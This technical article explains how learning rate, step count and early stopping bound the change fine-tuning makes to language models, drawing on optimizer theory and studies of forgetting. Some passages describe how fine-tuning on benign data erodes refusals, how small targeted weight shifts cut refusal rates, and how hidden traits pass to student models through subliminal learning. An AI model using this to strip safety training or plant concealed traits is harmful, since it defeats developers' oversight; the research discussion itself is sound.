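# How learning rate, step count and early stopping shape the behavior of fine-tuned language models

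## How learning rate, step count and stopping limit the change fine-tuning makes

Fine-tuning is further training that developers give a language model after its first, general training, usually to make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do a particular job well. It makes many small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text the model produces. Before the run begins, the developer chooses how large each change may be and roughly how many there will be. Those choices limit how far the finished model can end up from the starting model, even when the training objective includes nothing to keep the two close.

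### From pretraining to a finished assistant

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows this by prompting the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences.

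Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first of those later stages. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses scores for whole answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. The language model then generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, often with an explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), takes its reward from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct.

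These stages follow one another, so one run often starts from a model that an earlier run produced. For example, a company that fine-tunes a chat model on its own customer records starts with a model that has already had safety training.

### The settings of a training run

Training processes examples in groups called batches. For each batch, the computer calculates the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error. It then updates all the weights once, which is called a step. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. The learning rate scales the size of each update.

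*AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a robotics project, used fairly typical settings. It fine-tuned a planning model of 9 billion weights on 40,047 examples in batches of 64, so one epoch took 626 steps. Its schedule raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁵ over ten warmup steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. It also used gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds a threshold (here 1.0), so that one unusual batch cannot change the model drastically. It saved ten checkpoints, compared them on data held out from training, and kept the one from step 563. This is early stopping in the broad sense, which means ending a run or choosing a saved checkpoint before the training objective has stopped improving.

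The number of fine-tuning steps varies widely between studies. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used 1,024 steps of SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and about 420 steps of RLHF at 10⁻⁶. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model went through 13,466 steps of SFT, 2,905 of DPO and 2,604 in each of two RLVR stages. By comparison, its first pretraining stage took 1.9 million steps.

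A large dataset also doesn't have to mean many steps, because each batch can be large. *Olmo 3* (2025) used a million tokens in each SFT batch for its 7-billion-weight models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained a model of the same size on 250 billion tokens of SFT data, an amount that would once have counted as pretraining, but did so in 2,500 steps of around 100 million tokens each. That is fewer steps than in the billion-weight model's DPO stage.

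Developers can also restrict the directions in which a model's weights can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, giving W′ = W + BA. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used LoRA to train 83 million parameters in a model of 3 billion, or 2.8 percent. The learning rate and step count still limit how far B and A move.

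### A ceiling on weight movement

With plain gradient descent, each step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient. Write θ₀ for the starting weights, θ_T for the weights after T steps, and η_t and g_t for the learning rate and gradient at step t. The total change is the sum of the steps, and a sum of steps can never be longer than their lengths added up:

‖θ_T − θ₀‖ ≤ η₁‖g₁‖ + η₂‖g₂‖ + … + η_T‖g_T‖

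Without clipping, this guarantee is weak because gradients can be arbitrarily large. With clipping at 1.0, the right-hand side is at most the sum of the learning rates, which the developer knows before seeing any data.

Almost everyone fine-tunes language models with Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), or its close variant AdamW, rather than with plain gradient descent. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. If a weight's gradient stays constant, the division gives exactly 1 (or −1), so the weight moves by the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values mostly cancel in the first average, so the weight hardly moves. As a rule of thumb,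 then, each weight moves by at most roughly the learning rate per step.

A weight can take a step larger than the learning rate if its gradient has long been near zero and then suddenly becomes large, because the average of squares catches up slowly. *Adam* puts the limit for such a step at about 3.2 times the learning rate under default settings, but this is too low. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) constructed a sequence of gradients that reaches 6.57 times the learning rate, and they give 7.27 times as the true worst case. With the settings that most large language models now use, the worst case falls to 1.16 times. Miahi and Belilovsky expect steps in real runs to stay near or below the learning rate, although they did not measure this during training.

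Suppose a developer fine-tunes on 15,000 examples for three epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With a batch size of 64, each epoch takes 235 steps, counting the last, partly filled batch, and the full run takes 705. Raising the batch size to 256 reduces this to 59 steps per epoch and 177 for the run. These are ordinary choices; *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) used the same learning rate and number of epochs on 10,000 examples, with a batch size of 16.

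| | Batch size 64 | Batch size 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 705 | 177 |
| Ceiling per weight, constant rate | 0.014 | 0.0035 |
| Ceiling per weight, rate falling steadily to zero | 0.007 | 0.0018 |
| Typical movement if every step's direction were random, constant rate | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

For comparison, Miahi and Belilovsky found median weight sizes between 0.010 and 0.018 in five models, with means up to about 0.02. At the smaller batch size, the ceiling is therefore nearly as large as a typical weight, which would allow the run to rewrite the model more or less completely. At the larger batch size, it is perhaps a fifth to a third of a typical weight. The data and objective are the same in both columns.

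The meaning of these numbers depends on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent with clipping at 1.0, 0.014 would limit the combined movement of all the weights. Adam applies that limit to each weight separately, so a model with 7 billion weights could move a combined distance of nearly 1,200, about 80,000 times as far. Clipping does little to lower Adam's limit because Adam rescales whatever gradient it receives.

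Adding up per-step limits this way works for any run with a fixed schedule. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) does this for eight trainable numbers and ten Adam steps, and finds that the numbers can move a combined distance of at most about 28.75 times the learning rate.

### Why real movement is much smaller

A weight reaches the ceiling only if it moves in the same direction at every step. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that distance grows as the learning rate times the number of steps when successive updates have the same sign. Once the model fits the data and mostly noise remains, the signs fluctuate, and distance grows only as the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. They trained small models at three learning rates and found the square-root pattern late in training. The last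 row of the table uses the square-root formula, which reduces the gap between the two batch sizes from a factor of four to a factor of two. The true gap could be smaller still, because larger batches have less noisy gradients.

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) allows a rough check of the ceiling. It re-ran the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, which takes 2,955 steps with a learning rate that peaks at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and then declines steadily. Under that schedule, each weight can change by at most about 0.0037. If the model's weights are similar in size to those Miahi and Belilovsky found elsewhere, that is more than a tenth of a typical weight. The model moved by only 0.085 percent of its weight norm (the length of all its weights taken as one vector), which is more than a hundred times less than the ceiling.

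The number format can also keep weights from changing. Many training programs store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight tends to be rounded away. Shiromani fine-tuned a small model this way without keeping a more precise copy of the weights. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 99 percent of the weights could never change, compared with 36 to 46 percent at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering the learning rate in such a setup therefore makes updates smaller and also freezes more of the weights, which the developer may not realize.

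### Three distances from the starting model

Up to this point, "far" has meant distance between weights, which is usually measured as the length of the change divided by the length of the starting weights. In *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, Li and Zhang (2021) computed this ratio for each layer of an image classifier and found that it was small in every layer, though larger in the top layers than in the bottom ones.

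Researchers can also compare the models' internal representations, the patterns of numbers a model computes between input and output. They feed both models the same text and compare the patterns, or check whether the tuned model still treats two inputs as equivalent when the starting model did.

The third measure is the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The KL divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over those tokens, where p is one model's probability for the token and q is the other's. It is zero when the models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. This measure is the closest to what a user would notice, but its value depends on which texts it is averaged over.

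A small change in a model's weights can produce a large change in its outputs. For example, a model might be about to begin its answer with either "Sorry" or "Sure", where the gap between the two scores is calculated by multiplying 4,096 internal numbers, each of size 1, by 4,096 weights and adding the results. If the gap starts at 1 in favor of "Sorry", the model refuses 73 percent of the time. Moving every weight by 0.0005, a few percent of its size, in the direction that favors "Sure" shifts the gap by about 2 and reduces refusals to 26 percent. The KL divergence is 0.48. Moving the same weights by the same amount in random directions changes the gap by only about 0.03, because the shifts mostly cancel. Refusals then change by less than a percentage point, and the KL divergence is around 0.0001.

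The effect of a weight update depends on its direction as well as its size. To measure how much direction matters in released models, Shiromani divided the KL divergence an update causes by the KL divergence a random change of the same size would cause. Long stretches of pretraining moved the weights by more than a third of their norm, yet the ratio on ordinary prose was about 1. SFT stages moved them by about 15 percent and had ratios around 5. DPO stages moved them by a thousandth or less and had ratios from about 400 to 23,000. In most of Shiromani's own SFT and DPO runs, the ratio fell as the weights moved farther from their starting point, so the first stretch of movement had more effect than the same distance later on. Halving the distance the weights move therefore need not halve the change in behavior.

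In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an 8-billion-weight model to 91 percent on a set of grade-school math problems by adjusting just 13 numbers. Limiting how many numbers can change is different from limiting how far the weights move, but the result gives reason to doubt that a tightly restricted update must be harmless.

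A model's representations can also change more slowly than its outputs. Luo and colleagues trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that lacked half the rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but they still interpreted those rules correctly in text they were given, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more steps. A model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone stopped writing French long before step 100, while its representations of French persisted until after that point. In larger code-writing models, the researchers saw this lag only in some cases.

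### What staying close preserves

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common understanding that gradient descent tends to find solutions near the model it starts from. Such a preference is called implicit regularization when it comes from the training process and is not part of the objective. For simple linear models, SLDS LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning* equates stopping after T steps with a penalty on weight size of strength about 1/(T × learning rate).

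Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its starting point preserves the starting model's behavior, good or bad. If that model refuses dangerous requests, a run that changes it less is more likely to leave the refusals intact. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B for one epoch on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then tested it with harmful requests. Before the run, a GPT-4 judge rated 0.3 percent of its answers highly harmful. That share rose to 16.1 percent with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128, and to 46.4 percent with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16. The lower learning rate and larger batch size protected the model somewhat, but hardly enough to make the run safe. More steps raise the limit on how much the model can change, but the harmful share did not rise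 steadily with longer training. It was 16.7 percent after three epochs and 13.0 percent after five.

If the starting model lacks safety training, keeping the fine-tuned model close to it is a disadvantage. A short run at a low learning rate may teach the model to decline the requests in the training set while leaving most of what it learned in pretraining unchanged. When Luo and colleagues put French back into the training data before the representations had decayed, their model recovered the language immediately. They connect this to safety training, where a model can stop showing an unwanted behavior and still keep the representations behind it. Training for only a few steps may therefore be reassuring to a developer worried about damaging a safe model, but much less so to one trying to make an unsafe model safe.

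How much of a fine-tuned model's similarity to its starting model is due to the learning rate, step count and stopping point? Would a safety claim made at one learning rate and step count still hold at another? One view is that low learning rates and short runs implicitly penalize change, so training finds solutions near the starting model. Another is that the data and objective mostly determine how far a model drifts, and these settings usually have little effect. A third is that limiting training only delays changes that a longer run or a higher learning rate would produce.

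## The view that training settings act as an unstated penalty on change

A developer can keep a fine-tuned model close to its starting model by including a penalty on the squared distance between the two models' weights in the training objective. On one view, a short run at a low learning rate has nearly the same effect without the penalty. The best evidence comes from least squares, which fits a linear model by minimizing squared errors and can be solved exactly.

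### Why weakly supported changes take longer

The speed of training in any direction depends on the curvature of the loss in that direction, written λ. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient grows as the weights move away from their best values. For example, if the loss is half the average squared error, a feature that equals 1 or −1 in every training example gives its weight a curvature of 1. A feature that equals 1 or −1 in one example in a hundred, and 0 in the rest, gives its weight a curvature of 0.01.

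Along a direction with curvature λ, let w₀ be the starting value and w* the value that fits the data best. The gradient at w is λ(w − w*), so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ηλ. After T small steps the remaining fraction is (1 − ηλ)^T, which is very close to e^(−λt), where t = ηT is the total training time. The share of the needed change that the run has made is therefore:

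1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose the developer adds a penalty of ½ρ(w − w₀)² and trains to convergence. The gradients of the loss and the penalty then cancel, so λ(w* − w) = ρ(w − w₀), and w ends up a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the way from w₀ to w*. If ρ = 1/t, this fraction is λ/(λ + 1/t).

| Training time t | Curvature λ | Change made by stopping at t | Change made under a penalty of 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
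| 10 | 1 | almost 100% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 63% | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | almost 100% | 99% |

At t = 10, the rare feature's weight has barely moved, while the common feature's weight has stopped changing. By t = 100, the rare feature's weight has moved most of the way to its final value. If a safety behavior depends on directions that the fine-tuning examples push against only weakly, a short run would leave the behavior mostly intact, but a long run would not.

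The two methods differ most where curvature is high, because the explicit penalty keeps holding the weight back there. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derived the penalty that reproduces early stopping exactly. Its strength along each direction is λ/(e^(λt) − 1), where λ is the curvature and t is the training time. At t = 10, the strength is 0.095 for a curvature of 0.01, close to 1/t, but only about 0.00005 for a curvature of 1. Early stopping therefore penalizes change mainly in directions that have little effect on the fit to the data.

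### How close early stopping comes to an explicit penalty

Ridge regression is least squares with a squared penalty, and statisticians have long linked it to early stopping. Ali and colleagues trace early stopping to Strand's 1974 work on inverse problems, and they credit Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007) with pointing out that both methods shrink the solution more in some directions than in others.

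Ali and colleagues also proved that stopping at time t gives at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with a penalty of 1/t, where risk is the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights. This bound holds for any features and any stopping time. The proof compares the two shares in the table. The share of the change still to be made is never larger under early stopping than under ridge regression, so the error from underfitting is never larger either. The share already made is at most 1.30 times as large, and the error from fitting noise grows with the square of that share, which gives 1.69. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio of the two risks was 1.004 when both methods used their best settings. The proof assumes that training starts from weights of zero, but it extends to a pretrained start if every weight is measured as a change from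 w₀.

Early stopping can also beat the explicit penalty. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent always comes within a constant factor of ridge regression's risk, while ridge regression can do far worse on some problems even with the best penalty. However, *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) describes a setting in which the best penalty gives nearly the best accuracy the data allow, but the best stopping time does not. The two results are compatible because a constant factor allows for a small, permanent disadvantage.

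How strong a penalty a given training time implies depends on the optimizer. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, compared a momentum run of length t with ridge regression at a penalty of 2/t² and found that the run's risk was at most 1.54 times that of ridge regression. Doubling the length of a momentum run therefore quarters the implied penalty, whereas under plain gradient descent it halves it.

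*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to any starting point and any smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) loss. It scored the weights after T steps at learning rate η on the loss plus a distance penalty of strength 1/(4ηT). That score is never worse than the best achievable score under a penalty four times as strong. The match is looser than in least squares. According to Wu and colleagues, for every smooth convex problem, the distance traveled under early stopping is between 0.585 and 3.415 times the distance under the matching penalty, and the two directions of travel differ by at most 45 degrees. A developer who needs to know how far a model has moved could therefore be wrong by more than a factor of three, which is a large error.

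### Directions the data never touch

Large models often have enough weights to fit their training examples perfectly in many ways. In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights, w₀. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its features, so training can only add multiples of those features to w₀.

Suppose a linear model's two weights start at (1, 1), and it trains on a single example with features (2, 1) and a target of 8. The model first predicts 3. Gradient descent moves the weights along the direction (2, 1) until they reach (3, 2), where the prediction is 8. Every other perfect fit is farther from the start. The combination w₁ − 2w₂ stays at −1 throughout, however many steps training takes. Paik and colleagues call this result "folklore" and prove it for any smooth convex loss whose best solutions form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional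 equivalent.

This protection comes from the data and the linearity of the model, not from the learning rate or the number of steps. It holds only if the data's support for a direction is exactly zero. A feature that appears in one example in a million gives a curvature of 10⁻⁶, and its weight makes half the needed change by the time t reaches about 693,000.

Language models usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct token. If a linear model can classify every training example correctly, this loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied the simplest such model. Without stopping, the weights grew forever and the excess loss on new data went to infinity, whereas with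 early stopping the excess loss vanished and the weights stayed near those that an explicit penalty would give. The weights still do not change in directions that no training example touches, because the gradient is a sum of multiples of the examples. In all other directions, the stopping point matters more than it does in least squares.

"Nearest" also means different things for different optimizers. Paik and colleagues analyze one method that adjusts probabilities directly. Suppose it chooses among a fixed list of options, each with a fixed average loss. Each step multiplies an option's probability by e^(−η × loss) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After T steps, the result is exactly the distribution that minimizes average loss plus a KL penalty of strength 1/(ηT). This exact match does not hold for reinforcement learning on a language model, because that changes weights rather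 than a list of probabilities.

### Lazy and rich training

These results apply to a neural network only if it is nearly linear in its weights, so that its output after training is close to

f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(w₀), the gradient of the output at the starting weights, is a fixed list of features, one per weight, and training only changes how much each feature counts. In this setting, called the lazy regime, the least-squares formulas hold, with curvatures that depend on how the gradient features vary across the training examples. The neural tangent kernel is the matrix of inner products between the examples' gradient features.

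In the rich regime, the features change during training. Curvatures change with them, so 1 − e^(−λt) no longer predicts how far the weights will move in each direction. The data can also begin to affect directions that they did not affect at the start.

Fine-tuning seems more likely to be lazy than training from scratch, because the model already has useful features. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* recounts the theory behind this. Jacot and colleagues proved that infinitely wide networks train lazily. Malladi and colleagues later showed that language models fine-tuned with suitable prompts can also train lazily, though this did not happen in every case they tested.

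The same paper describes fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA and AdamW with varying strengths of an explicit penalty on distance from the starting point. On a sentiment task, the weights moved a distance of 2.52 without the penalty, and the model reached 91.6 percent accuracy. A moderate penalty cut the distance to 0.70, and accuracy was 93.0 percent. The ordinary run had therefore moved more than three times as far as it needed to, which would be hard to explain if the training settings had already kept the model near the closest good solution. On a grammar task, the ordinary run moved less, and the same penalty cut the distance from 0.96 to 0.69 with accuracy about the same.

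Moving the weights less did not reliably make the model more linear. On the sentiment task, the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation was 2.79 with no penalty and 3.40 with a weak one. It fell to 1.71 only under the strongest penalty, which also reduced accuracy.

### A theory of early stopping for pretrained models

Developers commonly fine-tune for two to five epochs. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) try to explain why so few are enough. They treat a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as nearly linear around its pretrained weights, and they split its error into three parts. The error from the part of the target not yet learned shrinks with training, while the errors from fitting noise and from gradual changes in the kernel grow.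 The best stopping time balances the three, and it comes early if the pretrained model is already close to the target. If training stops then, the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/√N as the number of fine-tuning examples, N, grows.

The proof assumes squared error, plain gradient descent, a very wide network and a learning rate that shrinks as the network widens. It also requires pretraining to have been lazy, meaning that it left the weights close to their random starting values, and closer in wider networks. This is hard to reconcile with Shiromani's measurements, in which long stretches of pretraining moved the weights by more than a third of their norm. Sun and Raskutti also equate early stopping with a ridge penalty equal to the total training time. By the derivation above, the penalty should be the inverse of that time, since longer training restrains the weights less.

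Their experiments used GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. For each task, they used 100 examples to estimate how steeply the kernel's strength falls from its strongest direction to its weakest. The theory predicts that tasks with a steeper fall need fewer examples. Of three classification tasks, Amazon reviews had the steepest fall, and the model came close to its best accuracy on them with fewer than 500 examples. Paraphrase detection needed more examples and textual inference needed the most, as predicted. Three tasks that involved rating sentence similarity also followed the predicted order. With only three tasks in each group, chance alone would produce both orders one time in 36.

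Sun and Raskutti could not compute the theoretical stopping time, so they stopped training when error on held-out data stopped improving. Their experiments therefore support the theory's account of which tasks are easy to learn, but did not test whether stopping early preserves the model's other behavior.

### Adam, noise and nonlinear networks

Adam creates the most serious difficulty for this view. Plain gradient descent is slow in weakly supported directions because the gradients there are small, but Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size. Suppose that batches contain 64 examples and that the earlier feature, which appears in one example in a hundred, pushes its weight the same way by the same amount each time it appears. Plain gradient descent moves this weight at 1 percent of the speed of a weight whose feature appears in every example, while Adam moves it at roughly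 63 percent. In a real model each feature involves many weights, so the effect would be less clean, but a short Adam run can still move the model in weakly supported directions.

Adam also undermines the nearest-solution result. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler method as a stand-in for Adam. This method moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. In the two-weight example, it goes from (1, 1) to about (2.67, 2.67). This fits the example, but the distance traveled is 2.36, compared with 2.24 to the nearest solution. It also changes w₁ − 2w₂ from −1 to −2.67, although the example does not constrain that combination. Weights whose gradient is zero at every step do not move, apart from the effect of any weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly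 toward zero.

The rough limit of 0.014 on how far each weight can move in the 705-step run still holds under Adam, because it does not depend on the shape of the loss. Under plain gradient descent, the same 0.014 would be the training time t, and the weights would make at least half the needed change only along directions with a curvature above about 49.

Random variation between batches is less of a problem. Each batch's gradient is still a sum of multiples of examples, so in a linear model plain stochastic gradient descent doesn't change the weights in directions orthogonal to every example. However, noise and large steps can introduce other kinds of penalty. Barrett and Dherin showed that gradient descent with learning rate η behaves as if the loss included an extra term of η/4 times the squared length of the gradient. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a gradient of length 1, this term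 is a negligible 0.000005.

Such effects can matter at the much higher learning rates common for image classifiers. D'Angelo and colleagues trained classifiers that ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but those trained with larger learning rates earlier in the run had lower test error. They attribute this to noisy training with large steps, which favors networks whose outputs are less sensitive to their weights. If so, raising the learning rate would weaken the penalty on distance but strengthen a penalty on this sensitivity.

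Even an explicit penalty such as weight decay may not work as a penalty. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch with AdamW, with and without weight decay. The weight decay acted as a change in the learning rate. When they removed it and adjusted the learning rate schedule to compensate, they got the same training curve, provided they used full numerical precision.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, tried to measure unstated penalties directly. If a model's weights minimize the loss plus some penalty, the two gradients must cancel, so the loss gradient left at the end of a run contains information about the penalty. In least squares, their method recovered the early-stopping penalty that Ali and colleagues had derived, which weakened toward zero as the number of steps grew. They then turned to digit classifiers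 trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. A single squared penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. When they replaced dropout with that penalty and retrained, the new networks did not match the originals' test performance. Dropout is a different technique from early stopping, but the result gives reason to doubt that one simple penalty can summarize the training of a nonlinear network.

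### What a short distance guarantees

Some theorists skip the comparison with penalties and ask what follows if a fine-tuned model has stayed close to its start. Li and Zhang proved a bound for networks in which each layer i may move at most a distance Dᵢ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it has this form:

loss on new data ≤ training loss + ε + (P/ε) × √((D₁² + … + D_L²)/n)

Here n is the number of fine-tuning examples, L is the number of layers, ε is a small allowance and P grows with the product of the layers' sizes. Smaller distances give a better guarantee, but the bound is far too loose to use numerically and is more useful as a guide to which quantities matter. In a 16-layer network where each layer's size plus its distance limit equals 2, P is about half a million, so the bound exceeds any realistic loss unless the dataset is enormous.

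The bound also applies only to new examples of the fine-tuning task. A model could satisfy it and still stop refusing requests it should refuse, because those requests may not resemble anything in the fine-tuning data.

Li and Zhang's experiments give the view mixed support. Early in fine-tuning on data with many wrong labels, their image classifiers had not yet fitted those labels. This matches the least-squares prediction that training fits consistent patterns before noise. But explicit distance limits narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy more than early stopping did, so the two were not interchangeable.

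Restraining a model's weights can even strengthen an unwanted behavior. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, from the teacher model that generated its training data, although the data have no visible connection to the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students with LoRA and penalized the size of the added matrices. With the penalty, high-rank students acquired the trait about as strongly as unpenalized low-rank students, or more so. In a related DPO experiment, a stronger penalty on divergence from the starting model also increased transfer. With full fine-tuning, a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights increased transfer only slightly. These penalties were explicit, but a short run at a low learning rate could have the same side effect if it does act like one.

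## The view that data and objective decide how far a model drifts

Two fine-tuning runs with the same learning rate and number of steps can end at very different distances from the starting model. Training changes the model little if the training answers resemble what it would have written, and much more if they come from a source that writes differently. On this view, the data and the objective determine how far a model moves, and optimizer settings matter only through the distance they produce.

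*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared models pretrained with and without a small amount of data from the fine-tuning domain. Those pretrained with it began fine-tuning with a lower loss on that domain, needed less adaptation, and forgot less general knowledge.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. SFT usually trains a model on answers from another source, while reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current model during training.

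### Reinforcement learning and SFT at equal new-task performance

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a chat model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, separately on math problems, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can in simulation. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning on the language tasks. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The SFT runs used the same prompts, with correct answers from stronger models for math (DeepSeek R1) and chemistry (GPT-4o).

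The language models were tested for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. The robot model was tested on opening and closing drawers.

A badly chosen learning rate can make any method appear to cause forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared only the best trade-offs each method achieved. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on old tasks hardly changed. SFT reached similar new-task performance only with substantial losses on old tasks. The losses were worst when the new task was math, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in old-task scores. On chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old abilities at moderate new-task accuracy but lost them quickly as that accuracy rose.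 SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

### KL divergence on the new task as a predictor

Searching for a quantity that predicts forgetting takes far more runs than is practical with language models, so the researchers built a small version of the experiment. They trained a three-layer network on clothing images and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The digit task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so for a picture of a 6, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all counted as correct. One SFT dataset labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. The researchers used 15 learning rates, two schedules and one or two epochs, and included checkpoints from the middle of runs, which gave about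 500 models per method.

The points for reinforcement learning and both SFT datasets fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned networks, measured on the digit task. A quadratic fit accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change accounted for only 34 to 58 percent, and measures of change in internal representations for 52 to 55 percent. For the language models, the KL fit accounted for 71 percent.

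A predictor of this kind would be very useful because a developer could compute it from the new task alone, without knowing which old abilities to test. Runs at every learning rate lay on the same curve, which fits the claim that settings matter only through distance. Settings could still have a large influence on the distance itself. The learning rates in the miniature task ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, and presumably produced much of the spread along that curve.

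Two other experiments are better evidence for the role of data. In the first, the researchers built an ideal SFT dataset for the digit task. For each image, they took the starting network's probabilities, removed the digits of the wrong parity, rescaled the rest and drew labels from the result. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the second, SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. SFT can therefore cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if the answers it trains on are well chosen.

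Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate the effect of this from that of on-policy sampling, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. Reinforcement learning that only reinforced correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from right and wrong answers written by other models, behaved like SFT. The difference therefore seems to have come from the source of the answers rather than from the penalty on wrong ones.

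### Why a model's own samples favor nearby solutions

Suppose a question has three equally correct answers, A, B and C. The starting model gives them very different probabilities and answers wrongly half the time.

| | Starting model | After training on its own correct answers | After training on a dataset that always gives C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| B (correct) | 9% | 18% | 0% |
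| C (correct) | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

If the model samples 100 answers, about 40 will be A, 9 will be B, one will be C and 50 will be wrong. Removing the wrong answers and training on the other 50 doubles the probability of each correct answer and leaves their proportions unchanged. The KL divergence from the original model is then log 2, or 0.69. This is the lowest possible for a model that always answers correctly, because any split among A, B and C other than 80/18/2 would increase it. In the next round every sample is correct and earns the same reward, so GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. SFT on the other dataset also produces a model that scores 100 percent, but it keeps shifting probability until the model answers only C, which it almost never gave before.

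Shenfeld and colleagues prove the filtering step for any finite set of answers. They also prove that repeating it leads to the nearest fully correct distribution the model can represent, though under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. One condition is that each update nearly matches the filtered distribution before the model samples again, whereas ordinary runs take small steps. If each answer in the example had its own adjustable score, small steps would raise A's score faster than B's, because the model samples A more often. With enough training, nearly all the probability would go to A, giving a KL divergence of 0.92, above the minimum but far below 4.61.

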